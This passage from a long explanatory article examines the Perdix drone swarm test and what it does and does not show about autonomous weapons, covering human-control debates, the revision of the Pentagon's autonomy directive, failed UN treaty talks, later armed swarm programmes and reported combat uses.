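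A human in the loop could therefore become a person who presses "yes" every few seconds. This would technically keep Roper's promise but provide very little of the control that campaigners want. The army could add operators, but needing more people would again limit the scale of its attacks, and Russell worried about autonomy because it removes that limit.

Weapons makers draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. In a later report that CBS reissued with the Perdix segment, Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, told 60 Minutes that if an operator had to map out every action, "you would be better off just remotely piloting it". He said that all of Anduril's weapons have a kill switch, which puts a person "on the loop", able to stop the weapon but not required to approve each strike. A kill switch is a safeguard against a swarm that keeps attacking the wrong things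 for several minutes, but it does little about a single bad strike, which is over before anyone can react.

The Strategic Capabilities Office offered a different reassurance, that a swarm running a fixed play stays predictable. One decision by the operator at the start would control everything that followed, so the operator would not need to judge a hundred separate events.

This is convincing for surveillance. If the play is to watch a field, it hardly matters which drone watches which corner, and a mistake leaves a gap in the pictures. In an attack, the operator can predict that the swarm will search the valley for trucks and stay inside it, but not which trucks will be there or whether the software will mistake an ambulance for one. A fixed play limits what the drones try to do, but the results also depend on what is in the area and how well the drones recognise it, and the SCO never reported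 testing their recognition.

Tight limits on area and time reduce the problem by reducing the number of things the swarm could meet, which is why the Directive relies on them. The Directive also requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Swarms are an obvious place to look for it because the group's behaviour comes from many drones reacting to one another. The limit on Perdix was not necessarily permanent. The SCO expected the next generation to include "more advanced autonomy", but did not say whether the drones would still be unable to change their plays.

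### The rules in December 2026

The Directive is now under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026) that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the policy and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

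The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is closer to having a human on the loop than to having one approve each attack. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it does not order the Pentagon to drop the phrase from the Directive. There will also be a classified annex, so the public may not see all of the new rules.

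Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed. In a letter quoted by DefenseScoop, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to "friendly fire and civilian harm incidents", and that an enemy might trigger them by manipulating systems the military had fielded too quickly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. That would suit swarms, in which no single drone carries out every step.

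Meanwhile, the Pentagon is pressing ahead with autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials were working to set up a new command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

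The United States has long opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023, the Harvard clinic listed it among the countries that had consistently resisted negotiating a binding agreement since talks began in 2014. The latest attempt came at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Part-way through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules, which was not enough because the conference decides by consensus.

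*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Russia's refusal was decisive in this account, although the headline blames both countries. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) also lists the United States and Israel as opponents of a binding treaty.

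The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Government experts will keep drafting it until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology. For now, the Pentagon decides how much human control an American swarm needs, subject only to the general law of war.

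## What an unarmed swarm can prove about autonomous weapons

The warning that writers draw from Perdix rests on an argument in four steps:

1. The China Lake flight showed that cheap drones can coordinate without a pilot for each one.
2. Coordination is the hard part of building an armed swarm, and adding a weapon is easy.
3. A military that can build armed swarms will build them.
4. Countries therefore need rules before such weapons spread.

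The flight is direct evidence only for the claim about coordination. The other claims depend on engineering that the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) did not report testing, and on what governments later chose to do.

### How well the drones coordinated

In Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD’s Pathfinder to Progressive Projects*, published about eight months after the flight, Roper gave some details missing from the SCO's announcements. More than 90 per cent of the 103 drones survived their release. The team removed drones from the swarm to test whether the others would detect their absence and whether the removed drones could rejoin. Any drone that did not respond within 60 seconds got a "kill signal".

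Roper, the programme director, concluded that the software let the swarm "work as a team without us telling it what to do". This was his own assessment, given without published data, but it describes a real test of coordination.

Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, used a stricter definition, in which the drones in a true swarm interact, share goals and respond to their surroundings as a group. Many displays that the press calls swarms do not meet it, including the drone show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, where each aircraft flew a set pattern. Specialists disagree about the word, however, and Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, used the same show as an example of swarm behaviour. Perdix did well on interaction and shared goals. The evidence that it could respond to its surroundings is weaker, because the published accounts describe drones reacting to one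 another over a test range, with no enemy. Verbruggen called the demonstrations up to 2021 "proto-swarms" at best.

Some of the achievement was bureaucratic. Cummings told Smithsonian magazine that the test was significant because it happened at all, and Roper's later account explains why. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019), he recalled that range officials had asked for a flight plan for each drone. He had none, so he offered to draw a box that the drones would not leave. That boundary is a sensible safeguard over an empty range, but it would do much less to protect people inside the box if the drones were armed.

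### Whether the weapon is the easy part

Atherton judged autonomy to be harder than weaponization, but cautioned in the same Popular Science article that Perdix was a breakthrough "for autonomy and for swarms, not for lethality".

The flight did little to test that judgment, because nothing in the public record shows Perdix recognising a target, telling a civilian from a combatant, getting past a defence or carrying a warhead. Adding one of these abilities also makes it harder to add the others because, as Verbruggen pointed out, small, cheap drones have little room for power, processing and sensors.

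Telling civilians from combatants may be the hardest of these tasks. Kallenborn gave the example of a weapon deciding whether a person is carrying a rifle or a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow. Even if it gets that right, the person with the rifle may be a farmer, and a wounded soldier may no longer be a lawful target. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually do better than soldiers, partly because a robot is expendable and so can hold its fire. Kallenborn replied that some of these advantages matter only once machines approach human judgment, and that armies will not want to lose valuable robots either. Better image recognition helps a weapon tell a rifle from a rake, but working out why a farmer has a rifle is a different kind of problem.

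An attacker who does not care about civilians can skip most of this work, and Atherton is largely right in that case. For a military that intends to obey the law of war, the missing part could be harder than what the SCO demonstrated.

Kallenborn distinguishes a swarm, whose drones coordinate with one another, from drones "en masse", a large group coordinated entirely by people or preset programmes. An enemy can attack a swarm by jamming the messages between its drones. Drones en masse do not have this weakness, although jammers can still cut them off from their operators. The coordination between drones that made Perdix impressive therefore also gives an enemy another way to attack it.

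Atherton presumed that the swarm could keep flying through a preset list of objectives if it lost contact with its controller. DARPA tested this idea with other aircraft in its CODE programme in late 2018. When communications failed, the aircraft completed their mission without live human direction, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This ability is useful in a surveillance drone, but in an armed one, jamming would cut off the person who is supposed to approve the attack, so the designers would have to decide in advance whether the drones should stop or carry on.

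### "Other missions" and the fate of Perdix

Perdix can be seen as a surveillance tool that the press mistook for a weapon. The official papers support this view, and some of the coverage was wrong. Szoldra (2017) wrote that the drones could "attack an enemy like a swarm of killer bees", which nobody had shown. Even Kallenborn, who considers some swarms weapons of mass destruction, wrote that an unarmed swarm is "clearly no weapon".

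But the SCO had left open the possibility of "other missions" and a more autonomous seventh generation, and Roper told Air Force Magazine that the team could now start thinking about payloads, "which is the fun part". He said surveillance would remain a staple but not the only use, and he would not describe the others because he wanted to preserve surprise. Warrior Maven, a military technology site, quoted him on using many Perdix drones for "a saturation approach", which suggests sending more drones than an enemy can handle.

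Roper also said the team had thought of the swarm's final manoeuvre only after arriving at China Lake and had programmed it into the drones within hours. If the software can change that quickly, the limits on one flight are weak evidence of the limits on later ones.

These two views are compatible, because one is about the drone that flew and the other is about where the programme might go. Neither proves there was a plan to add explosives, since a payload could equally be a decoy or a jammer. In 2019, after leaving the SCO, Roper still listed "Is it a weapons system?" among the questions the military had to answer before swarming could leave the laboratory.

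In January 2017, the Strategic Capabilities Office was looking for companies that could mass-produce Perdix and build 1,000 drones that year. Roper had told Defense One that a decision on handing Perdix to the Air Force would come at the end of the next fiscal year, in September 2017. By mid-2017, he was describing small purchases and constant improvement as an alternative to buying 100,000 drones and storing them for a decade.

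The last clear trace of Perdix is in *Advanced Innovative Technologies* (2018), a February 2018 budget document from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It lists "Perdix Gen 7", a drone with more endurance and processing power for several kinds of mission. The budget gives $1.6 million for fiscal year 2017 and $7.0 million for 2018, and requests $10.9 million for 2019, less than 1 per cent of the SCO's $1.43 billion request. The new drone's first flight tests were due in 2019, although Roper had expected the designs by the end of summer 2017 and had spoken of a new generation every six or seven months.

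The budget entry does not mention an order for 1,000 drones or an armed version. It also can't show how the programme ended or whether any service adopted the drone.

### The armed programmes that followed

The same budget includes SCO projects on coordination between actual weapons. One, Motley Crew, was meant to let weapons work with one another, and the office requested $44.7 million for it in 2019, about four times as much as for Perdix. Another, Sea Mob, developed boats that could swarm, and the SCO planned to pass it to the Navy and Marine Corps.

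The Air Force's Golden Horde programme started with an existing guided weapon, the Small Diameter Bomb. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Golden Horde Colosseum* describes a version with radios that let a group of bombs share data and "locate, identify, and defeat" targets. This partly supports Atherton, because the Air Force already had the explosive weapon and needed to add the coordination.

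Golden Horde also shows that coordination was far from enough to make a finished weapon. In a December 2020 test, two weapons used a playbook much like the one for Perdix, and the mission failed because they bombed the wrong target, according to Verbruggen. A similar mistake by a surveillance swarm would produce pictures of the wrong place. Verbruggen's article does not explain the error, so the test doesn't show whether coordination or targeting is harder.

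Other projects came closer to the armed swarm that commentators had imagined. In a 2020 demonstration, the military launched several low-cost cruise missiles within minutes, and the missiles reacted to threats and worked together to identify targets, according to Defense Media Network. The War Zone reported that the Air Force cancelled a related missile programme, Gray Wolf, in 2019 and shifted its attention to Golden Horde. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last field experiment of the OFFSET swarm programme, held at Fort Campbell that year.

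In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to buy and field thousands of expendable, autonomous uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. In November 2024, it chose companies to supply software that would help the systems work together. DefenseScoop (2025) found that the number fielded after two years was below the target. Responsibility for Replicator then passed to a new group called DAWG, according to The Washington Times (2025).

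*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, argued that the United States needed autonomous weapons. The paper, whose timeline of Replicator runs to late 2024, estimated that fully autonomous weapons suitable for defending Taiwan were at least five years away, citing limits on power, computing and training data.

In April 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). SOFX's *Pentagon Requests $75 Billion for Drones, but $53.6 Billion Hinges on Reconciliation* (2026) reports that most of the wider $75 billion drone request depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

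Spending more on drones does not necessarily mean spending more on swarms. The Drone Dominance programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones for combat units over two years, and the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* focuses on quantity and on cutting the price of each drone from $5,000 to $2,300. The Air Force has also planned up to 2,000 uncrewed combat aircraft at $25 million to $30 million each. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, these aircraft would engage enemy aircraft and air defences on their own once a pilot authorized it. How much control the pilot keeps depends on whether the authorization covers one target or many.

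The prediction that a capable military would pursue armed swarms has therefore held up fairly well, but not the prediction that it would do so by arming something like Perdix. Even the programmes that began with weapons took years and missed some of their goals, and their weapons sometimes failed to hit their targets.

### Swarms and autonomous attacks in combat

News reports use "swarm" for attacks that work in different ways. Verbruggen objected to the word in coverage of the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, where preset programmes or remote pilots controlled the drones. How an attack works affects what it can show about autonomous weapons.

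| Kind of attack | How it works | Reported case | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many drones launched together | People or preset programmes coordinate the drones | 13 drones against Russian bases in Syria, January 2018 | The damage, which the two sides dispute |
| Coordinated swarm | The drones exchange information and adjust to one another | Israeli drones over Gaza, May 2021 | How far people directed any attacks |
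| Drones that choose targets | Software selects a target and attacks it without further human action | Ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024 | Whether it happened as described |

These kinds can overlap, but a coordinated swarm can leave every choice of target to a person, and a single drone can choose a target without being part of a swarm. Perdix coordinated but did not attack, so only the Gaza case resembles what it demonstrated.

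In *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn identifies Israel as the first state to use a drone swarm in combat. The operation came three months after Verbruggen had told readers not to expect a swarm overhead "any time soon". Ceasefire.ca, a Canadian peace site, presented it as a reason to hurry towards a ban on killer robots. The operation is good evidence that coordination works outside a test range, but weaker evidence about killer robots, because using a swarm does not establish that software chose whom to attack.

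The report from Ukraine is more relevant to the choice of targets. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human input in the final decision. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and emerged in June 2026, about two years after the event. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human input.

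A developer stands to gain from such a story, and drones that cut their links leave few records to check. If the story is true, software was selecting whom to kill by 2024, at least in one small test. It still would not show that the ten drones coordinated as Perdix did, or that they could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The operators may have assumed that almost anyone the drones found near a heavily contested town would be a soldier.

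### Which swarms would count as weapons of mass destruction

People fear armed swarms partly because of their size. In a 2020 paper, Kallenborn asked whether they belong with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and compared how much harm each could do, the moral objections to each and how each causes injury.

Swarms meet the criterion for harm because they can grow. Ten thousand drones with large bombs or missiles would exceed almost any threshold for mass casualties. Swarms do not have a distinctive way of causing injury, since their explosives and bullets work like any others. Kallenborn sees no moral difference between a swarm and another long-range weapon if people choose the targets. But a swarm whose software chooses targets and cannot reliably spare civilians is indiscriminate in much the same way as poison gas.

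Kallenborn therefore reserved the label for swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous, meaning they move and choose targets by themselves. Movement matters because it makes a weapon harder to confine. A gun turret that picks its own targets on the Antarctic ice threatens almost nobody, but one on wheels could reach a research station. Perdix moved by itself, but it was unarmed and did not choose targets.

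Treaties already forbid countries to place weapons of mass destruction on the seabed or the Moon, and Kallenborn argued that classifying these swarms as such weapons would extend the bans to them. But the classification depends on the software being bad at telling people apart. Software that did this better would weaken Kallenborn's reason for the classification, while making the selective massacre that Russell fears easier to carry out.

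### Whether rules should come before the weapons

*The upside and downside of swarming drones*, Irving Lachow's 2017 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that governments should consider the risks of drone swarms before the technology matured. According to the summary that OODA Loop reproduces, swarms could save lives and expensive equipment in battle, but they could also escape meaningful human control and spread quickly.

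Kallenborn thought the spread of swarming was already "virtually inevitable" if students could develop it. That would make a ban on the basic technology hopeless, and probably undesirable. In 2019, the Air Force's laboratory helped run a contest in which teams used simulated swarms to map wildfires, and one of its advisers said the lessons applied "very well" to Air Force interests. Rules about arming swarms, or about letting them choose human targets, would not prevent their use in firefighting.

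Verbruggen described why such rules are hard to time. Governments can't easily predict what a technology will do until it is in wide use, and by then it is much harder to restrict. Most arms-control treaties also deal with individual weapons, but much of a swarm's danger comes from how its members act together. An inspector who took apart one Perdix would find a small unarmed aircraft made of commercial parts. To know what a hundred of them could do, the inspector would also need to see the software and payloads they would carry on their next flight.
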